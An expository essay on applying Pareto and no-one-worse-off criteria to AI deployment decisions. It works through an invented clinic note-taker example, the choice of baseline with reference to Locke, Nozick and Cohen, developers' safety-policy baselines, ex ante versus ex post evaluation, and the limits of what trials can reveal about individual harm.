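# No-one-worse-off and Pareto criteria for deploying AI that serves some stakeholders imperfectly

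## What the no-one-worse-off test asks of an AI system

The no-one-worse-off test is a proposed standard for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. A system passes only if every stakeholder does at least as well with it as under some baseline, which in the simplest case is life without the system. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects, including people who never use it. The gains can be very unequal, and some people may gain nothing, but the system fails if it leaves even one stakeholder worse off.

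The no-one-worse-off test comes from welfare economics, which judges policies by how people fare under them. Most of its terms are named after Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist who introduced the criterion in the 1890s. Among work on AI, *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) comes close to stating the test outright. It describes high-stakes deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder finds the system acceptable against their own minimum standard, which is often the system already in use.

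### A note-taker and three groups of patients

Suppose a clinic wants an AI note-taker, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. It understands some groups of patients better than others. Group 1 speaks the majority language in a common accent, group 2 has a less common accent, and group 3 switches between two languages while talking. The clinic can choose one of four versions or continue without AI. The invented scores below represent each group's welfare, where 50 is the current level, with the doctor typing the notes.

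| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 48 |
| D | 51 | 50 | 50 |

Real AI note-takers have shown signs of the same unevenness. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with twelve Dutch family doctors and found that an AI scribe cut documentation time by 42.7 seconds per consultation. The doctors also reported that its summaries tended to be worse for patients who switched between languages. In *Perspective*, Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026) argue that the risks fall disproportionately on certain speakers, such as people with speech disorders.

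Accent is a less clear case. *Beyond Time Saved* describes an evaluation in which four speech recognizers all did significantly worse for Black home-care patients than for White ones. But in the simulations in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, accent made no significant difference to the total number of errors, while one kind of speech impairment cut accuracy substantially. The first result concerns transcripts and the second concerns finished summaries, so both may be true. A gap between groups does not by itself mean that either group is worse off than before. Group 3, for example, gets less from option B than group 1 does but still gains ten points.

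Two definitions do most of the work from here on. Write uᵢ(x) for the welfare of group i under option x. In the compact form that Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give for games:

- Option y is a weak Pareto improvement on x if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every i. It is a strict Pareto improvement if, in addition, uⱼ(y) > uⱼ(x) for at least one j.
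- Option x is Pareto-optimal within a set of options if no option in the set is a strict Pareto improvement on x.

"Pareto improvement" on its own normally means a strict Pareto improvement. The no-one-worse-off test requires only a weak one, with the baseline as x, so a note-taker that changed nothing for anybody would pass.

Compared with using no AI, option A brings changes of +30, +10 and 0, option B +20, +15 and +10, and option D +1, 0 and 0. All three are Pareto improvements. Option C brings +45, +25 and −2, and fails the test because of the two-point loss.

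A, B and C in the table are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any of them to another option would make some group worse off. C is not a Pareto improvement on no AI, but it is still optimal because every other option gives group 1 less. D is a Pareto improvement on no AI, but A and B each give every group at least as much as D and some group more, so D is not optimal.

The two verdicts differ because improvement is relative to one fixed point, while optimality depends on all the other available options. If a vendor offered a new option worth (80, 65, 60), A and B would both stop being Pareto-optimal, but they would still pass the test against no AI.

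Pareto optimality also guarantees very little about fairness. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) define it to mean that an AI system should not produce an output if it could have produced another that every stakeholder likes at least as much and some stakeholder likes more. They warn that an output can meet this condition while being ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for everyone else. A note-taker with scores of (100, 0, 0) would be Pareto-optimal on the clinic's menu.

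Neither criterion can rank A against B, because group 1 does ten points better under A, while group 2 does five points better under B and group 3 does ten points better. Just, Hueth and Schmitz, in the textbook chapter *Pareto optimality and the Pareto criterion*, call such pairs "Pareto-noncomparable". This is different from a tie, because if A and B were equally good, one extra point for group 1 would make A better than B. Adding that point gives (81, 60, 50), which is better than A but still cannot be ranked against B.

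The clinic needs a further principle to choose between them. One candidate appears in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), which describes an algorithm that acts for whichever agents delegate their decisions to it. It picks the actions that give those agents the highest total welfare without leaving any of them worse off. The same rule would select option B, which totals 195 against 190 for A. But calculating a total requires adding one group's points to another's, which the test was meant to avoid.

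### Why the test appeals

A clinic director who added up the columns would buy option C, whose total of 218 is the highest in the table. Adding them assumes that a point for group 1 is worth the same as a point for group 3. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and his school held that economists, as economists, should not make such judgments. Kanbur (2005) recounts in *Pareto's Revenge* that they could then call a change an improvement only when it made somebody better off and nobody worse off.

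If all of group 3's scores in the clinic example are multiplied by ten, as if that group's welfare were measured in smaller units, B's total becomes 735 and C's becomes 650, which reverses their ranking by total. Every verdict about Pareto improvement and Pareto optimality stays the same, because those verdicts compare each group's scores only with its own scores under other options. Choo and colleagues point to the same advantage in their model, where each stakeholder applies a private measure and nobody has to convert one measure into another.

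Totals and averages can also hide people who are made worse off. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained two versions of a model that screens people for sleep apnea, one with information on sex and age group and one without. On the training data of 1,152 people, adding this information lowered the overall error rate from 20.4 to 19.4 percent, but raised it from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30. The pattern also appeared in test data.

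Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a remedy that starts with a no-one-worse-off condition, meaning that each group should expect predictions at least as accurate as those of the generic model. They add a second condition, that no group should do better with the predictions tailored to another group.

The other attraction of the test is that it prevents one group from having to complain that it was sacrificed for the rest. Group 3 can say under option C that it is made worse off so that everyone else gets better notes, but no group can say this under A or B.

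As a young economist, Kanbur was outraged that the no-one-worse-off criterion could not approve of taking a dollar from a billionaire to give to a pauper. He became more sympathetic to it by considering two people who are equally poor. One reform makes the first person 100 better off and the second 30 worse off, while a costlier version makes each of them 30 better off. The first version reduces total poverty more, by 70 rather than 60. Kanbur prefers the second because he does not accept that one poor person's gain cancels out another's loss. He also argues, on practical grounds, that losers resist and the fight uses up part of what the reform would have gained.

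Kanbur's argument applies reasonably well to the clinic, since all three groups start from the same position. It would apply less well if group 3 were the clinic's most privileged patients. Kanbur would still take from the rich where they could not block it.

A guarantee against loss may also make people more willing to let an algorithm act for them. In the experiments in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, reinforcement-learning agents always chose to delegate to the algorithm with this guarantee. The agents were software playing simple games, so the result is only suggestive about patients.

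The test is still not neutral. Just, Hueth and Schmitz call the case for Pareto improvements a widely accepted value judgment, but they note that some people would reject it if policy after policy made the rich richer and left the poor where they were. Option A somewhat resembles this pattern. Group 3 loses nothing, but it can fairly ask why group 1 took most of the surplus.

### Worse off by what measure, and judged when

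"Worse off" can refer to at least three things: welfare, or how well a person's life goes; preference satisfaction, or whether the person gets what they would have chosen; and resources, or what the person has to work with, such as money or a doctor's time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that versions of the Pareto principle differ in whether they define improvement by preferences or by some notion of wellbeing. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, gives an example that separates resources from the other two. A group shares out a basket of fruit, then swaps apples for cherries until nobody can enjoy their share more without someone else enjoying theirs less. The swaps increase enjoyment without changing the total amount of fruit.

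In a clinic, the measures can give opposite results for the same patient. Better notes lead to better treatment, so her welfare rises, but she would rather not have a microphone in the room, so she is worse off by her own preferences. Her time with the doctor stays the same. In the Dutch study, total consultation time did not change significantly. Most doctors and patients thought the tool could make it harder to bring up subjects such as addiction or domestic violence, although most patients said it did not inhibit them personally. Suriyakumar and colleagues instead measure predictive accuracy, a proxy for welfare that is much easier to measure.

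The result can also depend on whether the test is applied ex ante, to people's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, to how they actually fare. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin every morning and runs B on heads and C on tails. Before the toss, a patient in group 3 can expect (60 + 48) / 2 = 54, which is more than 50, so the arrangement passes ex ante. If the coin lands tails, she ends the day at 48, so the arrangement fails ex post.

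Choo and colleagues build their model around random mixtures of options, like the coin flip, on the grounds that companies already send part of their traffic to one AI model and part to a fallback. In one of their examples, three stakeholders face three options, and every option is unacceptable to one of them. But all three accept a mixture that uses the options with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 percent. Stakeholders in the model judge a mixture by its expected utility, which is the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so the test is ex ante.

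In the clinic's table, a coin toss between B and C gives the three groups expected scores of 82.5, 70 and 54, all higher than their scores under A. Option A is therefore Pareto-optimal only if the clinic must pick one version and stick to it.

### Three choices that fix the test

Even with a measure and a time of judgment settled, applying "no one worse off" requires choosing which baseline to use, whose position to compare with it, and whose beliefs to judge by.

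The clinic's baseline so far has been no AI. Suriyakumar and colleagues use a generic model as the baseline, and Choo and colleagues mention the system now in production, a previously approved policy or a conservative fallback. The choice of baseline can change whether a system passes the test. If the clinic were already running B, switching to A would leave groups 2 and 3 worse off, so A would fail.

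Listing only patients in the clinic's table is a decision about whose position counts. Doctors also have a stake. Those in the Dutch study mostly spent less time on notes, but they had to correct nearly every summary, and one found that the tool sometimes added to the workload. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the public at large, except the company that controls the system, because it decides what the system does. Adding anyone to the list can make the test harder to pass but never easier. Whoever applies the test must also decide whether to compare individuals or groups, since an average of 50 for group 3 could conceal a patient at 40.

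Any ex ante judgment depends on beliefs about probabilities and outcomes, and people disagree about these. The clinic may trust its scores while a patient in group 3 expects option C to leave her at 35. She then values the morning coin toss at (60 + 35) / 2 = 47.5, so she expects to be worse off.

People can disagree about the baseline in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets −9. A coin toss to decide who swerves would be worth 3 to each driver. If each is confident of getting 5 without it, both will see the coin as a loss and turn it down. They cannot both be right, because no outcome gives the two drivers more than 6 in total. On any forecast they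 shared, at least one of them would do no worse with the coin.

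## Choosing the baseline to compare with

Under option A, the patients in group 3, who switch between two languages, score 50. Whether A makes them worse off depends on what the clinic compares that 50 with.

Five comparisons are worth taking seriously, and adding some detail to the example gives a figure for each. The doctors currently type their notes with some help from human note-takers, which gives group 3 its score of 50. Without an AI tool, the clinic would have spent the money on interpreters and raised group 3 to 58. A rival vendor sells a tool that would give group 3 a score of 54. The clinic promises in its charter to give every patient a standard of care equivalent to 70. The clinic also plans to dismiss the note-takers once the AI is running. If it then switched the AI off, the doctors would have to type all their notes without help, and group 3 would fall to 35.

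The table shows how far group 3 ends up above or below each baseline under options A, B and C.

| Baseline | Group 3's score | A (50) | B (60) | C (48) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just before deployment | 50 | 0, pass | +10, pass | −2, fail |
| Future without the AI | 58 | −8, fail | +2, pass | −10, fail |
| Best available alternative | 54 | −4, fail | +6, pass | −6, fail |
| Entitlement | 70 | −20, fail | −10, fail | −22, fail |
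| AI switched off after dismissals | 35 | +15, pass | +25, pass | +13, pass |

Option A passes against two baselines and fails against three, even though group 3 gets the same notes in every row. Option C fails by two points against life before the AI, but passes comfortably when the baseline is the situation after the note-takers have gone.

### What each baseline measures

The situation just before deployment is the easiest baseline to measure. The clinic can survey patients in March, launch in April and survey them again in the summer. This baseline suits anyone who wants to check a verdict against records instead of forecasts.

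Its weakness is that every change after the launch counts as an effect of the AI. Suppose the clinic's only bilingual doctor is about to retire, and group 3 would drop to 44 with or without new software. A tool that held the group at 48 would fail, even though the group would be four points worse off without it.

The same baseline also leaves out gains that people were about to receive. In the blog post *Pareto Fail*, Bruenig argues that nobody has yet received next year's income, so no way of distributing it takes away anything that anyone used to have. He was replying to people who use the Pareto criterion to defend free markets and oppose redistribution. But the argument works about as well for a clinic that wants to cancel the interpreters it had planned for group 3, since group 3 has never had them either.

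We can fix both problems by comparing with what would have happened without the AI. This comparison isolates the difference the AI makes, which is presumably what a patient wants to know when she asks whether the tool has harmed her. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so somebody has to forecast it, and the clinic has an interest in a gloomy forecast.

Worse, the clinic partly controls what would have happened without the AI. If the director scraps the interpreter plan a week before buying the AI, she can truthfully say that group 3 would have stayed at 50, and option A passes. A careful reviewer would therefore ask whether the clinic dropped the plan because of the AI.

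Patients' own expectations are a poor substitute for a forecast. Bruenig guesses that what Americans expect to earn adds up to three times the country's future income. If so, every policy would disappoint some of them.

The best available alternative is the natural baseline for a buyer. If the rival tool would give group 3 a score of 54, choosing A leaves the group four points worse off than it could have been. This baseline guards against a vendor whose tool looks good only when compared with a poor one. Safety researchers use this kind of baseline when they compare self-driving cars with human drivers.

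The "best" alternative can differ between groups. Among the clinic's own options, groups 1 and 2 do best under C, while group 3 does best under B. If each group's baseline is the option that serves it best, the scores to match are 95, 75 and 60, and none of the clinic's options matches all three. An option can pass this version of the test only if it is the best one for every group, and the clinic could choose such an option without the test. Using a single alternative for everyone avoids this problem, but the clinic then has to justify its choice of alternative and account for the price. If the rival tool is three times as expensive, the clinic may have to cut something else that group 3 relies on.

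Entitlement appeals to people who think the present arrangement already treats someone unfairly, since comparing with an unjust starting point can let a bad deployment pass. But having no AI also falls short of the charter's standard of 70, by 20 points, so an option's failure to meet that standard gives the clinic no reason to stay as it is. Option B would raise group 3 from 50 to 60, and rejecting it for not reaching 70 would leave the group further from what the clinic owes it. Entitlement seems to work better as a measure of how far the clinic still has to go than as a reason to veto partial improvements.

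It also requires a theory of what people are owed. The charter settles that question here, but most disputes about AI have no charter. The Pareto criterion was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such theories.

The switched-off baseline is the right one for a narrow question, namely whether to turn the system off tomorrow morning. Group 3 would lose 15 points if the clinic did so under option A, and a responsible director would want to know that. A vendor will naturally quote the same figure when the contract comes up for renewal. But it says very little about whether the clinic should have bought the tool in the first place, because the clinic created the score of 35 by dismissing the note-takers. (Writers on superintelligence have a related dispute, over whether to compare with a world that has no such AI or with one where the AI exists and does nothing.)

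The future without the AI seems to be the best of the five baselines for the original decision to deploy, provided that someone other than the deployer forecasts it. Philosophers have tried this kind of baseline for private property, and their results depend heavily on the details.

### Locke's proviso and Nozick's baseline

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, provided there is "enough and as good left in common for others". This condition is now called the Lockean proviso. In Locke's example, a man takes a long drink from a river, but nobody else loses anything because a whole river of the same water remains.

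Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, points out that in Locke's example of a man drinking from a river, no one could have been better off in any way if the man had not drunk. Locke did not need to choose a baseline, because the drinking meets the no-one-worse-off criterion against all of them.

Land is different because it runs out. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considers an argument that Locke's condition would then forbid all private property. In this argument, Z is the first person to find no good land left to claim. Y, who took the last plot, made Z worse off, so Y's claim was illegitimate. But then X, who claimed land just before Y, left Y with nothing that Y could legitimately claim, so X's claim was illegitimate too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

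Nozick blocks the argument by separating two kinds of loss. People can lose the chance to claim something and so improve their position, or lose the use of something they previously used freely. Only the loss of use counts in the version of the proviso he adopts. He also allows an owner who would otherwise violate it to compensate the people affected.

The distinction applies to the clinic only by analogy, but it separates the note-takers from the interpreters. Group 3 already benefits from the note-takers and could complain about losing them. The interpreters were an opportunity, so losing them would probably not give it grounds for complaint.

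This still leaves the baseline open. Nozick asks "no worse off than they would be how?" and concedes that the answer needs more investigation than he can give it. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* distinguishes two readings, on which an owner must not leave anyone worse off than they would be either in a world with no private ownership at all or in a world that lacks only this particular holding. For the clinic, the corresponding choice is between a world without AI and the same world as now, except that this clinic does not install this tool.

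The paper argues that Nozick meant a world with no ownership, partly because the narrower comparison would forbid far too much. It borrows an example from the philosopher Joachim Wündisch. Two people run logging businesses, and a third claims a forest and starts selling timber. The price falls and the first two lose money. They would have been better off if she had not claimed the forest, yet it would be odd to say she owes them compensation. Nozick explicitly excludes losses from this sort of competition.

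Comparing with a world without ownership has the opposite problem, because almost everything passes. Nozick argues that private property makes an economy far more productive, and he admits that this makes his baseline "so low" that violations arise only in catastrophes or on desert islands. For example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, and the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. A medical researcher who invents a treatment and sells it only on her own terms does nothing wrong by this standard, since anyone else can still get the chemicals she used.

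Cohen thinks the baseline is much too low. He imagines two people, here called Ann and Ben, living off land that nobody owns. Each grows 10 bushels of wheat (Cohen uses algebra; these numbers are invented). Ann then encloses so much of the land that Ben cannot live off the rest, and offers him 11 bushels to work for her. She organizes the work well, so total output rises from 20 bushels to 26, and she keeps 15. Ben has one bushel more than before, so Ann satisfies Nozick's proviso, at least if we ignore Ben's loss of independence.

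Cohen then varies what would have happened if Ben had enclosed the land first:

- If Ben is as good an organizer as Ann, he could have had the 15 bushels and paid her 11. Ann's advantage comes entirely from having moved first. Cohen asks why Ben should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served", especially if he held back out of consideration for her.
- If Ben is a much better organizer, Ann might have had 18 bushels and Ben 13. Her enclosure then leaves both of them worse off than they needed to be, and it still passes.

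In another variation, Ben is the only good organizer and designs the new system himself while working for Ann. Ann contributes only her claim to the land, but can still keep most of the gain.

These cases show that an arrangement can pass when compared with a world without ownership even if it uses the land very poorly and divides the proceeds very unevenly. Bruenig makes a similar point about whole economies. He says that Nozick moves from judging single acts of appropriation to judging an entire set of institutions, and that almost any set does better than none. A social democracy would pass as easily as a free market. Much the same may be true of AI. If the technology is productive enough, many ways of sharing the benefits will leave everyone better off than a world without it, and we cannot use the comparison to choose among them.

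Cohen also questions whether the land was ever free for anyone to take. If everyone owned it jointly, Ben could veto the enclosure even though he would gain a bushel from it, and could use that power to bargain for a larger share. Cohen compares this to a shared house, where one owner cannot wall off a third of the building for himself, no matter how valuable the part he leaves to the other. If the clinic's patients had similar joint control over its record-keeping, group 3 could refuse option A, which leaves it no worse off, and insist on B.

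One point in Nozick's favor is that a higher baseline has problems too. The demandingness paper quotes the philosopher David Schmidtz, who says that virtually no one thinks a particular appropriation stands much chance of passing the narrower comparison when resources are scarce. The book chapter *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* accepts a similar conclusion, arguing that no one has ever legitimately appropriated natural resources. Nozick's low baseline still protects each person separately, so an owner cannot defend one person's loss by pointing to gains for society as a whole.

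### How the baseline drifts

A baseline can also move after deployment. Suppose the clinic adopts option B, which raises group 3's score from 50 to 60, and dismisses the note-takers. Two years later the vendor replaces B with a cheaper version that scores 45. The clinic compares it with switching the AI off, which would now give group 3 a score of 35, so the new version passes by ten points. After a few more years the doctors are out of practice at writing notes, and switching the AI off would give group 3 only 25. Another version then scores 35 and again passes by ten points.

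Group 3 is now 15 points below where it was before the clinic bought any AI, even though every calculation was correct and nobody lied. The clinic compared each version with the realistic alternative at the time, but that alternative kept getting worse, largely because of the earlier deployments.

Comparing each version with its predecessor would have caught the drop from 60 to 45, but it might miss a slower decline. If reviewers treat each one-point loss as noise, ten updates can add up to a ten-point loss.

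Nozick has a partial answer. He holds that every title to property carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso, which continues to limit what the owner may do. If all the other water holes in a desert dry up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing to cause the drought. The clinic's position is weaker than this owner's, because the clinic got rid of the alternative itself. Nozick adds in a footnote that the case would be different if the owner's water hole survived only because he had taken special precautions. A vendor might say the same of a well-built tool, but this would not explain why the clinic had to get rid of the note-takers.

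Another answer is to fix the baseline at a date. AI developers have done this in their safety policies, which concern a model's contribution to severe harm rather than each stakeholder's welfare, but also need a baseline. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT was released. A developer that compared each model only with the previous year's models might find a small increase in risk each time and never notice the total.

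OpenAI uses a different baseline date, 2024, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to OpenAI researchers' baseline that year, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, contains both a fixed and a moving baseline. The middle tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks repeats the wording about 2021. The lowest tier includes models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", with no date, so a stronger model could fit that description as more capable AI becomes public. The wording of these policies may also change. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*,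 the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

Fixing the baseline at a set date prevents drift, but the baseline becomes unrealistic over time. If the clinic would have hired interpreters in its third year without AI, a baseline of 50 makes the AI look better than it should from that year on.

Nozick's discussion of patents suggests how to handle this. An inventor deprives nobody of an invention that would not otherwise exist. But somebody else would probably have invented it eventually, and from then on the patent keeps people from something they would have had. Nozick therefore suggests limiting patents to roughly the time an independent discovery would have taken. By the same reasoning, the clinic's baseline should be 50 for two years and 58 afterward. This again requires a forecast, but the forecast can only raise the baseline above the old score.

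### "Someone else would deploy it anyway"

Patents are also relevant to the excuse that deployers are perhaps most likely to offer. Suppose a vendor wants to sell the clinic option C, which leaves group 3 at 48. The vendor admits that this is below the current 50, but says that if it stays out of the market, a less careful rival will sell the clinic a tool that leaves group 3 at 44. Against this competitive baseline, C passes by four points.

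The excuse depends first of all on how likely the rival is to appear. Let the probability be p, and suppose that group 3 stays at 50 if no rival comes. Without C, the group's expected score is then:

50(1 − p) + 44p = 50 − 6p

Option C matches or beats this only if p is at least one third. That condition is not very demanding, but it relies on the rival's tool being much worse. If the rival would sell something exactly as good as C, the expected score without C is 50 − 2p, which is above C's 48 unless p equals 1. So a vendor who says that someone else would deploy the same thing has to be certain of it.

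The baseline also depends on when the rival would enter the market. If that takes a year, group 3 would have stayed at 50 until then without C, so C leaves it two points worse off for that year. Under Nozick's reasoning about patents, the vendor's excuse would apply only after the rival arrives.

If the vendor's baseline is what its competitors would have offered, it must also count the competitors who would have done better. Perhaps the next company in line would have offered the clinic option B. Group 3 would then have had 60, which is 12 more than it gets under C. This resembles Cohen's case in which Ben would have organized the land better than Ann, to the benefit of both.

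The excuse is flawed even when the forecast is correct. Suppose two vendors each have a tool that leaves group 3 at 48, and each knows for certain that the other will sell to the clinic if it does not. Neither vendor's own decision makes a difference to group 3, so each passes the test. But group 3 would have stayed at 50 if neither had sold, so the vendors together have made it worse off.

Nozick's proviso is more demanding here because it forbids owners to use property in ways that push others below their baseline, whether they act "in coordination with others or independently of them". Cohen's remark about Ben also applies. If Ann may profit because Ben held back, the rule rewards whoever is more ruthless. A competitive baseline does something similar by letting the least scrupulous company determine what counts as harm.

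The most serious defense of the competitive baseline is that one developer's restraint may achieve nothing, or even backfire. Anthropic adopted a version of this argument in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. The earlier policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The revised policy states that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In a later version, Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

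The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the revision as abandoning several commitments, including a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, is more sympathetic. It says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, but it is concerned that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, the competitive baseline falls further, and the next company can more easily make Anthropic's original argument.

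The argument about restraint is sound but limited. If the vendor's refusal would leave group 3 with something worse, refusing does the group no good. This might excuse selling a tool at all, but it does not excuse selling C when the vendor could offer B. The argument also gives the vendor a reason to support a rule that would bind its rivals, since such a rule could keep group 3 at 50.

OpenAI places some limits on using other developers' releases to excuse changes to its own safeguards. In judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its internal advisory group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has occurred, so a prediction is not enough. It must also judge that the adjustment does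 not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would if every developer followed it. But if a rival doesn't, OpenAI could stay slightly more protective than that rival and still weaken its own safeguards a lot. The condition on overall risk may not help much either, because the rival has already raised the level of risk from which OpenAI measures the increase.

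There is also some evidence that competitors do not always go ahead. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A competitor that justified its own release by predicting that OpenAI would ship Astra on schedule would have used the wrong baseline.

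## Finding out whether anyone is worse off

Suppose the clinic installs option B and uses group 3's score before the launch, 50, as its baseline. A year later it surveys the group and finds an average of 60, as planned. Some patients could still be worse off. The average would be 60 if 80 of every 100 patients rose to 65 and the other 20 fell to 40, perhaps because the software garbles one of their two languages.

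Group 3 as a whole has gained ten points, while a fifth of its members have lost ten. The clinic could also look at each patient's prospects before the launch. Nobody knew then which fifth would lose, so every patient had an 80 percent chance of 65 and a 20 percent chance of 40. The expected value is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60, so every patient could expect to gain.

Option B therefore passes if the clinic looks at group averages or prospects, and fails if it looks at how individuals actually fare. The result for prospects depends on what the clinic knows. If it had known that the unlucky patients all had the same second language, their prospects would have been 40, and B would have failed on that measure too.

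### Whether good prospects excuse bad outcomes

The case for judging by prospects is that each patient, thinking only of herself, would have taken the chance. The clinic can tell a patient who ended up at 40 that it did the best it could for her with the information it had. Doctors recommend vaccines on a similar basis, even though a few people have bad reactions to them.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that this excuse often fails. In their main example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can give both children an "equal" medicine, which leaves each with considerably impaired vision, or a "risky" one, which leaves one child with perfect vision and the other with a severe impairment. Under the risky medicine, each child has a 50 percent chance of perfect vision, and everyone agrees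 on the odds.

| Medicine | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected utility for each child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine is better for each child ex ante. But if Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would be choosing between 0.8 for both children and 1 for Adam with 0.65 for Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she cares enough about the worse-off child to choose the equal medicine, and she would do the same if she knew that Bill would be lucky. So she already knows what she would do with full information, and they argue that it would be irrational to do anything else.

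The same reasoning applies to the clinic if it knows that about 20 patients in every 100 will fall to 40 and only lacks their names. Whatever the names turn out to be, the list will contain people who are below the baseline. If the clinic would not install B over the objections of 20 patients it could name, it should not install B just because it can't name them yet. (With enough patients, it is nearly certain that somebody will be on the list.)

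The argument will not persuade a director who would make 20 known patients worse off to benefit the other 80. It also does not apply when full information would sometimes favor one option and sometimes the other, as when only one person's interests are at stake. The same is true of the clinic's morning coin toss between B and C, because only tails would leave a group below the baseline.

Defenders of prospects can reply that the unlucky child at least had a fair chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not rule this out. If a fair chance makes an unequal result less unfair, Teresa should include it in her description of the result. She must then ask whether 1 for one child and 0.65 for another who had an equal chance is better than 0.8 for both. Their argument does not settle that comparison, so the risky medicine could still be better.

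Another reply appeals to autonomy. If Adam and Bill were adults, both would ask for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that this request would rest on incomplete information, and that because Teresa owns the medicine, she does not take away a choice that is rightfully theirs. The point about ownership is less convincing for the clinic, because patients have some right to decide how a doctor records their visits.

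Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that someone who acts as a person's agent may have good reason to follow that person's prospects. They discuss a US government task force that recommended in 2009 against routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that for each woman the expected costs slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have prevented some early deaths. In their view, a doctor should not advise a patient to do something that she can expect to make her worse off, but public officials should also give weight to the women who will end up worst off.

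A clinic director is arguably in both positions. Prospects seem a reasonable justification when patients know the odds and can refuse the tool, but a weaker one when the director takes the risk for them. Prospects also matter more to patients who visit often. If the software fails at random in one consultation out of five, a patient who comes every month will get something close to the average over a few years, unlike a patient who comes once.

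Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can also depend on how we describe that person. We can apply this to Teresa's choice. Under the risky medicine, each child has an expected utility of 0.825 when described by name, but one of them has 0.65 when described as "the child who will be unlucky". The risky medicine is therefore better for everyone under one pair of descriptions and worse for someone under another. Mahtani concludes that the ex ante principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict which descriptions count.

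*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* favors a "supervaluationist" repair, under which, roughly, one option beats another only if it does so under every acceptable description. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) disputes this use of supervaluation. The strictness of the ex ante test depends on which descriptions are acceptable. If "the patient who will do worst" is one of them, the test becomes almost as strict as the ex post one.

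### What a perfect trial cannot reveal

A clinic that judges the AI by individual outcomes has to find out what those outcomes are. Suppose it randomly assigns patients to typed notes or AI notes and counts a visit as a success if the patient gets the right follow-up care. The success rate is 50 percent without the AI and 60 percent with it, and the trial is so large that chance doesn't affect these figures.

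Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows that the success rates with and without the AI are not enough to conclude that it helps ten percent of patients and harms nobody. Each patient would either succeed or fail without the AI, and either succeed or fail with it, so there are four types of patient. Let h be the percentage who would succeed without the AI and fail with it. Given h, the two success rates determine the percentages of the other three types.

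| Without AI | With AI | Effect of the AI | Percentage of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Success | None | 50 − h |
| Success | Failure | Harm | h |
| Failure | Success | Benefit | 10 + h |
| Failure | Failure | None | 40 − h |

The first two rows add up to 50, the success rate without the AI, and the first and third add up to 60, the rate with it. No row can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 40. The trial results would be the same whether the AI helps 10 percent of patients and harms nobody or helps 50 percent and harms 40 percent.

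In general, if p₀ is the success rate without the AI and p₁ the rate with it, the share of patients it harms satisfies:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

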